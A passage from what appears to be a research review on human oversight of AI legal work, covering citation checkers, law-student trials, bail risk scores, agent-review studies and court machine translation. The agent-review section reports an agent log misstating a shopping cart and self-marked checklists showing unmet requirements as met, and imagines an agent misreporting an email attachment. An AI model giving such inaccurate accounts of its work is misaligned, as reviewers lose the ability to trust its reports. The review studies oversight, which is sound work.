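| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 5% | 3.1 | 0.92 |

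So the assumed 10 per cent is realistic for some checkers but much too low for the GPT-5 agent. Using that agent, the lawyer would have to clear 17 flags to find fewer than two errors. These models are all older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

Precision also falls as errors become rarer. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong, compared with one in 20 in the example brief. The GPT-5 agent's precision would drop from 41 per cent on the benchmark to about 10 per cent on the brief. A lawyer who finds that nine flags in ten are false alarms may start dismissing flags without opening the case. If the lawyer dismissed one in five true flags, the combined detection rate would drop from 83 to 66 per cent.

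A lawyer can sensibly use a checker to decide what to read first, starting with the flagged citations and then reading the cases that the argument depends on, whether or not the checker flagged them. Where the rules require a lawyer to verify every citation personally, as California's will from January 2027, the checker can only help the lawyer decide the order in which to verify them.

### How often people catch these errors

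No study seems to have measured how often lawyers, law clerks or opposing counsel catch false citations without an automated checker. Lists of court cases cannot show this rate, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

The closest measurement is a by-product of Verma's study. Three legal analysts with litigation experience each judged 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs, without knowing which ones Verma had altered. Their answers matched the expected ones 88 per cent of the time for opinions and 84 per cent for briefs, with individual scores ranging from 70 to 96 per cent. The analysts had the cited document and knew they had to judge whether it supported the claim. A lawyer with 40 citations to check and a filing due that evening might do worse. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the expected answers, since a changed page can support the claim by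 chance.

Court cases show that opponents do miss such errors. In *Noland*, opposing counsel appear to have learned of the fabricated citations only when the court demanded an explanation. The judge in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* urged lawyers to be more diligent in flagging citation errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court itself discovered many erroneous citations in a brief.

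Lawyers also missed errors before they had AI. When the researchers checked the GPT-5 agent's apparent false alarms, they found 17 genuine mistakes in the original briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276, and another quoted a court as writing "jurisdiction over all" where it had written "jurisdiction of all". Most were slips of this kind, and a reader could still have found the right case. These 17 mistakes can't be used to calculate an error rate for human lawyers, because the researchers looked only where the agent had raised a flag. To measure how often lawyers catch errors, researchers could give them the benchmark's excerpts, a Westlaw account and a realistic deadline.

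## Experiments on people reviewing legal analysis and agents' work

A brief that passes every citation check can still leave out the client's best point or depend on a fact that the agent assumed and nobody confirmed. Finding errors like these takes judgment, and no experiment seems to have measured how often practising lawyers find them in an agent's brief. The closest evidence comes from studies of law students, judges who can overrule a computer's advice, and people checking agents' work on the web or in code.

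### Trials of law students using AI

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 59 law students realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing which students had used GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

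Later tools helped more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial led by Schwarcz and Sam Manning, 127 students from two law schools did six tasks. They worked without AI, with Vincent AI (a product that retrieves legal sources before answering) or with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering). Both tools substantially improved the work on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 38 to 140 per cent across five tasks, and that work done with Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

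Both trials compared students with and without AI, so neither isolates the effect of review. The hallucinations left in the finished work provide a little evidence about it, because students were free to remove them and didn't, but they may have removed others.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to measuring review. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how four professors gave about 100 upper-level students a sequence of tasks, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds details. The students first had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into one statement of a legal rule. The group that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 50 to 70 per cent better than the group without AI. Both groups then answered six multiple-choice questions and wrote a memo applying the rule to new facts, all without AI. The students who had used AI for the first task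 also wrote better memos. This is mildly encouraging for review because it suggests that a lawyer who learns an unfamiliar subject with AI can still reason about it alone, at least in the short run.

In the last task, every student had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Unlike in sign-off, the AI was revising a person's draft, but the students still had to decide which of its changes to accept. Some students with good memos apparently accepted changes they should have rejected.

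The pattern may be partly due to chance. An unchanged memo that first got a generous mark will tend to score lower when marked again, and one that got a harsh mark will tend to score higher. The trial also had no group that revised without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effect of hurrying at the end of a long session. Schwarcz acknowledged that fatigue and time pressure may have affected the revisions, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

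Of these legal trials, Worledge and colleagues' Los Angeles study of default judgments comes closest to isolating the effect of review. That effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In the detailed results, students who saw the AI's recommendations raised fewer false alarms than unaided students. When unaided students decided a file failed the payment date requirement, they were right 41 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for students with the AI. Both groups found more than 90 per cent of the real defects.

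AI assistance most clearly improved detection on the requirement that a debt buyer request no more than its complaint had claimed. Students with AI caught 17 of the 18 defects, and unaided students caught 11. However, about half of the files that the AI-assisted students rejected on this ground were sound, and the AI alone was slightly more accurate overall. Worledge and colleagues also found over-reliance on most requirements, where students accepted a wrong AI recommendation on a question that unaided students had answered correctly, but this affected only a few cases per requirement.

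### Whether the reviewer knows more than the AI

A reviewer who knows less than the AI will miss some of its errors and may introduce new ones. Even law professors may know less than the AI about basic contract law. Salinas and colleagues had 16 American professors write 40 questions of the kind their students ask, answer them, and then judge answers without knowing their source. The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in about 75 per cent of 2,918 comparisons, according to TaxProf Blog's *Salinas et al.: Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers*. The AI systems included Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

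The professors also flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI's answers and 12 per cent of their colleagues' as harmful to a student's learning, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. The researchers matched the AI's answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors were not simply rewarding longer answers. They may still have sometimes preferred fluent writing to correct law.

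This study suggests that review may be able to help only a little on such questions, though it did not measure review, because nobody corrected an answer. If a professor caught 60 per cent of the harmful AI answers, the error formula implies that review would do more good than harm only if the professor spoiled fewer than about 2 per cent of the other answers.

AI is less reliable where the law has recently changed. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer AI systems 60 short disputes under Indian contract law, with the names and dates removed. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) correctly answered all 20 questions about how contracts are formed, but only seven of ten about a 2018 amendment and related developments. The amendment limited judges' discretion to refuse to order a party to perform a contract. John and colleagues suspect that the many older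 judgments in the models' training data outweighed the new statute, although they could not observe this directly.

The models also had to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10, and ChatGPT gave four. Their prompt was to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised these scores. A lawyer who keeps up with Indian contract law would know about the amendment and could correct these answers, but one who reviewed only low-confidence answers would skip many of them.

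### Judges who can overrule a risk score

For years, many American criminal courts have given judges a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges can reject the score's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, that most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas that use facts such as age and past convictions. Research on the scores therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of current AI, but it does show how people with legal experience use a machine's recommendation.

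When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was right to overrule a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to release people on a promise to return or to require cash bail. Judges saw the recommendation of an instrument called the Public Safety Assessment in 948 randomly chosen hearings and did not see it in 943 others. Random assignment let the researchers compare the two groups' error rates without knowing what every defendant would have done.

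Judges in Dane County agreed with the instrument in 70 per cent of hearings without seeing its recommendation and in 75 per cent after seeing it. Seeing the recommendations did not measurably reduce the share of wrong decisions, but the judges improved on them by overruling some. Following the instrument every time would have led to more wrong decisions than leaving the judges to decide, mainly because judges would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

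Research in another American city found the opposite. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. For most of these judges, the overrides were no better than random. NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than the researchers estimated it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release as each judge did.

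About 10 per cent of the judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the rest, but seemed to make better use of facts the algorithm did not consider, such as a defendant's drug problem or ability to pay bail. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw later. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so about six beat the algorithm.

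The algorithms may explain much of the difference between the two places. In Dane County the instrument recommended cash bail too often, so judges had a lot to correct. For a sign-off rule, the more useful finding is probably that successful reviewers had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A lawyer who has met the client may know, for example, that a key witness has changed their story.

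Judges do not generally show the automation bias that critics of risk scores feared. Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of these scores in Virginia, where higher scores led to longer sentences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises their finding that judges used the scores less over time and continued to treat young defendants leniently despite their high scores. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges tended to depart from the recommendations towards longer sentences for Black defendants.

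But a recommendation can affect judges by shifting blame away from them. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges faced less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. A lawyer could also use a firm's approved AI product to deflect blame, although the lawyer's name would still be on the brief.

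Wider research suggests that risk scores have small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the tools were associated with modest reductions in jailing and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In another, the algorithm's advice made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. These results fit the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone.

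One possible reason judges resist the machine's advice in bail hearings is that they hear about the defendant and can form an opinion separately from the score. A lawyer asked to sign off on an agent's finished brief has no separate opinion to compare it with, unless they have already thought about how to answer the motion.

### Checking an agent's work on the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people in that position, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. As it works, it produces a trace that lists its steps and shows screenshots of the pages it visited.

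In the first study, participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect all the tuna appetiser recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and inspect the trace. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

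The aquarium errors resemble some that a lawyer would have to find in a brief. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants spotted this. An agent opposing a motion might similarly assume that a contract falls under California law because the client's office is there. The brief could then apply the wrong state's law even if every citation in it was accurate.

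The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written explanation that linked statements to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw a finished answer and judged whether it was correct.

| Type of summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
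|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification seems best for finding errors, but it also took the longest. Each type of summary also came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are probably more informative than the percentages. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. A lawyer who reads that the agent "searched for controlling authority, compared the cases and drafted the argument" could be similarly reassured without learning whether the search found anything useful.

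For the third study, the researchers added the lists of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original one to judge answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half of which were wrong. They judged 73 per cent of answers correctly with the original interface and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of only two answers out of 48. Those who correctly identified an error took an average of 271 seconds with the original interface and 230 with the new one.

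The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors (54 per cent) with each interface. The new interface helped only by preventing two rejections of correct answers. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average instead of 3.6. Twelve people are too few to establish the size of such effects, but a plausible cause is that the new interface put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even when it had not been met. A firm that lets an agent fill in the quality checklist for its own work would have the same problem.

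### Defects that pass automatic checks

Programming is convenient for studying oversight because researchers can test objectively whether code works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote Python code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic test and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic tests but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and fix mistakes themselves.

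Participants found and fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others produced evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

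A brief can have silent defects too. Suppose the agent's brief argues that the other side sued too late, and every citation passes the firm's checker. But the brief omits a signed agreement in the client's file that extended the deadline. A lawyer who works hard checking every cited case will find nothing wrong with them. To catch the omission, the lawyer needs to search the file for anything that might have extended the deadline, and no on-screen warning prompts that search.

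The time participants spent was a better sign of success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference may be the time needed to make the repair. Participants who fixed defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate were of little use for distinguishing good reviews from bad ones.

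Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. A firm's approval screen should therefore ask lawyers what they checked instead of how sure they are. The time a document spent open is also worth recording, but a long time may only mean that the lawyer left it open while doing something else.

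### What helped reviewers find more errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants learned after three tasks whether their solutions had been correct. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before getting these results and 51 per cent afterwards. Every participant got the results, so practice with the software may explain part of the gain. Participants' confidence barely changed. Other research also suggests that feedback helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people predicted reoffending considerably better in an experiment that gave them immediate feedback than in similar experiments that did not. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies of people working with AI.

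Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group included just six people, so the exact figures mean little, but regular AI users described the same thing in interviews before the experiment. One said that an invented article had "snapped me out of it" and led to more careful checking. A firm could put known errors into drafts to keep its lawyers alert, as long as the software prevented anyone from filing those drafts, but it would have to do this very often if the effect disappears after one correct document.

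Making evidence easy to check seems more promising than explaining how the AI reached its answer. The default judgment assistant in Los Angeles showed students the quotations and tables behind each recommendation and linked them to the original page. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that people could rely more on wrong recommendations when given explanations of the AI's reasoning, and less when given evidence they could verify. The flowchart's poor results in the agent study fit those findings. But the Los Angeles trial did not compare the assistant with a version that had no quotations, so it does not show how much the quotations contributed.

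Highlighting may help a reviewer more than summaries do. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. A lawyer checking whether a motion's third argument is in the agent's brief might do better with the relevant passages highlighted in both documents than with a summary.

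Researchers have also proposed cognitive forcing functions, which make reviewers think about a problem before or while they read the AI's answer. Both teams that studied agents discuss these measures, but neither tested one. In the running example, the lawyer could read the motion and list the arguments that any good opposition would need before reading the agent's brief, which might take 20 minutes. Comparing the brief with this list would be especially useful for finding omissions, although the lawyer and the agent could both omit the same argument.

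### Whether lawyers would do better

Lawyers have advantages over most of the people in these experiments because they know the subject and could lose money or their licence over a serious mistake. Knowledge of the subject probably helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of law, a firm should assign review to a lawyer who knows the field well, even if a colleague uses AI agents more often.

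Expertise doesn't make up for a lack of time. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. Worledge and colleagues examined a sample of 92 requests and found six that the court should have rejected outright, for reasons such as an expired time limit. The court had granted all six. Unaided students in the trial, who had more time and a checklist, rejected eight of 11 such cases. The comparison is imperfect because the cases differed and the students knew that researchers were studying them, but the students were new to the task and still did much better than an experienced, overworked court. A lawyer who gets the agent's brief an hour before the deadline may be closer to the court's position than to the students'.

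It is less clear how much the threat of punishment helps. Participants in the agent studies risked almost nothing, so lawyers would presumably take more care. But most of the programmers who missed a defect thought their code was fine. A penalty gives lawyers a reason not to skip checks knowingly. It does less to improve the work of a lawyer who has read the brief, opened the cases and believes the review is complete.

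A survey by John and colleagues suggests that personal experience of fabricated citations, as well as knowledge of the penalties, may affect how often people check citations. About 82 per cent of the 380 Indian law students who responded knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. The figures are self-reported, and the causation could be reversed, because students who check more citations will also find more fabricated ones.

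Some conditions in the experiments were easier than those in a law firm. Half of the answers in the last web study were wrong, as was the agent's initial code in two-thirds of the programming tasks. A good legal agent would make serious mistakes less often, and reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Programmers can also run code on a test case, but a lawyer has no similar way to test an argument before the judge reads it. Reviewers in the programming study reviewed one small function at a time, whereas a mistake in a brief may become apparent only when someone compares page 3 with page 19 and an email from last year.

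In other respects, reviewing may be easier for lawyers than it was for the participants. A lawyer who has handled a case for two years knows the documents far better than the participants knew their programming tasks, and can ask the client or a colleague about anything that looks odd.

The experiments provide the least evidence about reviewing agents' actions. The participant whose pizza order went wrong had asked for extra items and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. An agent could similarly report that it had attached the signed contract to an email when it had attached an earlier draft. Neither team measured how often people allow a harmful action when asked to approve it, so there is still no detection rate for the emails and filings that lawyers would have to approve.

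## Review of multilingual legal work

The email in the running example becomes much harder to approve if the lawyer can't read it. Suppose the client is a Chinese company in a dispute over a Japanese patent, and the agent writes to it in Chinese. The Japanese word for "patent" is 特許 (*tokkyo*), but the Chinese word is 专利 (*zhuānlì*). The Chinese characters that match the Japanese word, 特许 (*tèxǔ*), mean "special authorization" and usually refer to a government concession or commercial franchise. If the agent uses 特许, the client may think it is about to lose a franchise.

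A lawyer who reads only English cannot notice this. A colleague who reads Japanese but not Chinese could make things worse, because the wrong word looks almost the same as the correct Japanese one. *Building from Scratch* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of similar terms that differ in legal meaning. Another is 裁判, which means a court trial or judgment in Japanese but can also mean a referee in Chinese. The Chinese right to manage contracted rural land has no Japanese equivalent, so a reviewer has no correct term to compare the translation with and must judge whether an explanation is good enough.

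Having a person present doesn't help if they can't read the output. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for American state courts, describes a pilot in which a court's translation tool repeatedly translated "court" as various kinds of sports court. This confused both the visitors and the staff, who didn't speak the language and couldn't see what had gone wrong.

A lawyer who reads only one of the languages can still check a few things, such as names, sums of money, case numbers and whether a paragraph is missing. Spulak warns that a mistranslated hearing date could cause someone to lose a case by default, and a lawyer could catch that mistake if the date is in figures. But the lawyer will catch almost no mistakes in the meaning of words. Approving the email would still make the lawyer answerable for it, but would hardly improve the accuracy of the translation.

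### The two sources for the survey's claim

In proposing that lawyers sign off on AI agents' work, Liu and colleagues write that human oversight "has been shown to improve factual accuracy", particularly for high-stakes decisions and multilingual work. They cite Meng and colleagues' paper and an article on legal ethics, but neither measures any improvement from human review.

Meng and colleagues built a trilingual database of legal terms from 35 Chinese statutes and their English and Japanese translations. AI agents converted the documents to text, matched each Chinese article with its translations, extracted the legal terms and merged near-duplicates, which reduced the number of entries from 41,423 to 18,845. At least two or three human experts took part at every stage. Language revisers checked how the agents had divided the statutes, a senior translator checked every match between articles,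 and legal experts reviewed the terms and resolved ambiguities.

The tests used three of the statutes, which have 160 articles in total. Some tests compared extraction methods. On the Trade Union Law, for example, a single agent produced 279 terms, while two parallel agents plus a third that filled in missing translations produced 474. Other tests compared AI models. GPT-4.1 extracted at least one term from every article, while Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did so for only 68 per cent. These figures measure quantity more than accuracy, because the researchers counted an article as a success if the system extracted any term from it, even a wrong one.

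Three AI models then scored the quality of the terms, and their scores varied widely. DeepSeek-v3 gave its own translations 82 out of 100, GPT-4.1 gave them 91, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 25.

In the paper's human evaluation, five experts in legal translation and terminology rated samples of 100 terms from each of nine models. They rated Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 highest overall. The paper contains no comparison of the same terms before and after an expert corrected them.

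The experts' scores were also inconsistent. Meng and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.07 for translation quality. This measure is 1 if all raters give the same scores and close to 0 if the scores contain almost no information about differences between the items. Another statistic suggests that the experts ranked the models in a moderately similar order but used the scale differently. That is a problem for sign-off, because the person who signs a translation has to decide whether it is good enough, not just whether it is better than another one.

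The figures on hallucinated terms, meaning terms the statute did not contain or support, are more useful for a reviewer. These made up between 0 and 7 per cent of the terms, depending on the model and the statute. Across the three statutes, 56 of GPT-4.1's 1,311 terms were hallucinated (4.3 per cent), compared with 12 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1,355 (0.9 per cent). An expert would have to remove about 79 per cent of GPT-4.1's hallucinated terms to match the rate in Gemini's unreviewed output. Meng and colleagues don't report how many their experts removed. Some of these terms may be fairly harmless. For example, "real-name reporter" is a clumsy but literal translation of a phrase in the Chinese statute, where the English version refers to people "using their real names".

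Meng and colleagues say that their system can run without the experts but is more accurate with them. They could have tested this by running it both ways on the 160 articles. Instead, they argue for review on the grounds that the models made mistakes an expert could correct. That is a reason to try review, but it doesn't establish how many mistakes the experts found or whether they introduced any. The paper also describes the process that produced the final database as "fully automated", which makes the experts' contribution harder to judge.

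The survey's other source, *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law* (O'Grady and O'Grady, 2025), is by a law professor and the founder of a legal technology company. They propose that an AI agent act as a firm's ethics counsel and check the lawyers, which is nearly the reverse of sign-off. They quote an immigration lawyer who forgot to send the documents needed to start biometric checks and realised too late for the client's asylum hearing. They argue that an ethics agent would have seen the asylum application and sent the lawyer a reminder.

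The article illustrates the idea with invented messages from such an agent and reports no experiment. It cites one measured benefit of oversight, from a 2010 study in which law firms with a general counsel spent $1 million less on malpractice claims, but that study was about human lawyers advising other lawyers. The article doesn't discuss translation. O'Grady and O'Grady predict that people at firms will keep reviewing agents' final outputs.

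Part of the article counts against a sign-off rule. If agents eventually do most of a firm's work with little oversight, O'Grady and O'Grady think it would be "unreasonable and impractical" to hold individual lawyers accountable for it. They would shift much of the responsibility to the people who create the ethics agents and design the firm's workflows. The survey's claim about accuracy may still be true, but it needs evidence from another source.

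### Experiments on correcting machine translations

Translators call correcting a machine's translation "post-editing". *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) comes close to the comparison that the survey's sources lack, though it used general texts instead of legal ones. The researchers counted errors in translations before and after correction. Human editors and an AI model each reduced the total number of errors, whether the first version was good or bad. Their strengths were complementary, which suggests that using both would remove the most errors.

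The human editors also made fewer changes to human translations than to machine translations. The researchers suggest that machine-written text may contain unfamiliar patterns that make its errors easier to see. If that is right, reviewers could miss more errors as machine translations become more humanlike.

Reviewers may make unnecessary changes to translations. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten professional translators corrected documents in which half of the sentences came from a machine and half from other professionals. They didn't know which were which, and they changed the professionals' sentences almost as much as the machine's. The human translations may have had nearly as many faults, in which case a translator's own version is a less reliable standard than courts tend to assume. Or the translators may have rewritten acceptable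 sentences to suit their own taste. Each such change could introduce a mistake, so the false correction rate may well be higher for translations than for quotations.

Knowing the subject seems to matter as well as knowing the languages. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 experts in that field, and the other was four people with backgrounds in translation or linguistics. The experts' versions scored better on a measure that weighted each remaining error from 0 to 25 by severity.

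This doesn't prove that a bilingual lawyer would do better than a translator. The groups were small, the texts weren't legal, and the researchers had encouraged the experts to correct translations of their own papers, whose intended meaning they already knew. A lawyer checking the translation of a brief would have the same advantage if they had written the brief, but less of it if an agent had.

Minder and colleagues' method could be more useful to lawyers than their result. They labelled what the editor did to the machine's text and counted some changes as new errors. Researchers could use this method on translated contracts or judgments to measure the detection rate and the false correction rate.

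Research on legal texts has mostly tested translation systems rather than the people who check their output. *MILPaC* (2023) found that the leading systems of the time often made mistakes when translating legal texts into Indian languages. It recommended that machines write first drafts and people remain involved, but it did not test how well people corrected the drafts. It also found that automatic quality scores agreed well with human ratings only for translations into Hindi. A court that used such scores to decide which documents needed a translator's attention could therefore pick the wrong ones in other languages.

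Another option is to automate the correction. In *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025), a paper on translating Hong Kong's case law, an AI proofreader receives the original, the machine translation and a list of marked errors, and writes the final version. The quality of that version depends heavily on the person or system that marks the errors.

The value of review also varies with the language. Spulak cites a 2021 study of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions, which, like legal documents, use specialised terms. The translations were 94 per cent accurate in Spanish, 82 per cent in Chinese and only 55 per cent in Armenian. Current systems are probably much better, but the figures still illustrate the effect of review. A reviewer who corrected 60 per cent of errors and introduced errors into 3 per cent of correct passages would reduce the error rate from 45 to about 20 per cent in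 Armenian, but only from 6 to about 5 per cent in Spanish. Review therefore helps most in the languages that are translated least accurately, and firms will probably find it hardest to hire reviewers for those languages.

In asylum cases, the evidence is mainly individual reports. Spulak cites news coverage of translation apps that put some applications at risk. The coverage is a good reason to be careful but, like the lists of false citations, it can't provide a detection rate.

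### What courts ask for and what they do

Court policies on machine translation usually call for a translator and don't mention a lawyer. Spulak's guide advises courts never to use machine translation for courtroom interactions, and to have a professional legal translator review any machine-translated filing, form or legal information. California Courts' *Translation Checklist for the Courts* (2023) includes separate items on whether the American Translators Association has certified the translator and whether someone has double-checked the legal citations in the English original. Checking the citations before translation can prevent mistakes from being copied into other languages.

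The Ohio Supreme Court's rules let courts use AI translation only for writing that doesn't affect anyone's rights, such as signs and office hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations*. Courts must disclose the use of AI and should have a qualified translator or native speaker review the text "when possible".

India's Kerala High Court adopted a policy in July 2025 that is closer to a sign-off rule. Qualified translators or judges must verify AI translations of legal texts and case law, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Telangana Today reports that courts must also record which AI tools they used and how a person verified the results. Letting judges check the translations makes sense where they read both languages, since they also know the law.

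The number of translations may make careful checking difficult. Kerala's courts have used an AI tool to translate more than 5,400 judgments into Malayalam, the state's main language, under the supervision of three judges (The News Minute, *Kerala HC, District Courts use AI tool to translate judgements to Malayalam*). If the three judges had split the checking evenly, each would have had about 1,800 judgments to read. By March 2025, 14 of India's High Courts were using AI to translate judgments, according to a government answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament.

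*Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), published by the Superior Court of Orange County, California, describes the court's own AI tool for translating documents into Spanish and Vietnamese. A certified translator scored Spanish translations from this tool and from a Microsoft system without knowing which system had produced each one. The court's tool averaged 3.75 out of 5, and Microsoft's averaged 2.80.

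These scores are weak evidence about the translations' accuracy. The scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so a smooth sentence with the wrong legal term could have earned full marks. The scores also compared two systems and didn't measure what a translator's corrections added. The State Justice Institute says that combining machine translation with certified human review improved accuracy in Orange County, but the scores Sanchez and Howard presented don't test that claim.

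The court had planned to start using the tool in mid-September 2025, for one type of report in one juvenile dependency courtroom. In dependency cases, a judge may decide whether a child can stay with their parents. The reports can exceed 75 pages, and interpreters had been spending hours translating them on site. Because of a shortage of interpreters, the court instead began using the tool on 21 August for all reports in all its dependency courtrooms. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* says the court hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control, tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents. These measures are different from having a translator approve each report before a parent relies on it.

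Other courts have used machine translation much less formally. At least 32 county courts in California relied on it at counters and clerks' windows at various times between about 2020 and 2026, according to CRLA's *Language Access Advocates' Comments* (2026), a letter from advocates for people who speak little English. The letter describes a Spanish-speaking woman in an eviction case who couldn't get information from the court by phone or in person, because it had no Spanish-speaking staff or interpreters, and its recordings and signs were only in English. An unchecked translation might well have been better than nothing for her. A rule that requires a translator's approval could leave more people in her position unless the court also pays for enough translators.

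### Who should sign

One signature is enough for the email to the Chinese client only if the lawyer reads Chinese well and understands the relevant law in both countries. Otherwise a translator should sign off too, because the lawyer and the translator can each find mistakes that the other is likely to miss.

| Possible mistake in the Chinese email | Lawyer who reads only English | Certified translator | Lawyer who reads both languages |
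|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was already wrong in English | Can find it | Probably not | Can find it |
| A date or sum in figures is wrong | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |
| A sentence has lost the word "not" | No | Can find it | Can find it |
| An ordinary word has the wrong meaning | No | Can find it | Can find it |
| A legal term only partly matches the original | No | Depends on their legal knowledge | Depends on their knowledge of both legal systems |

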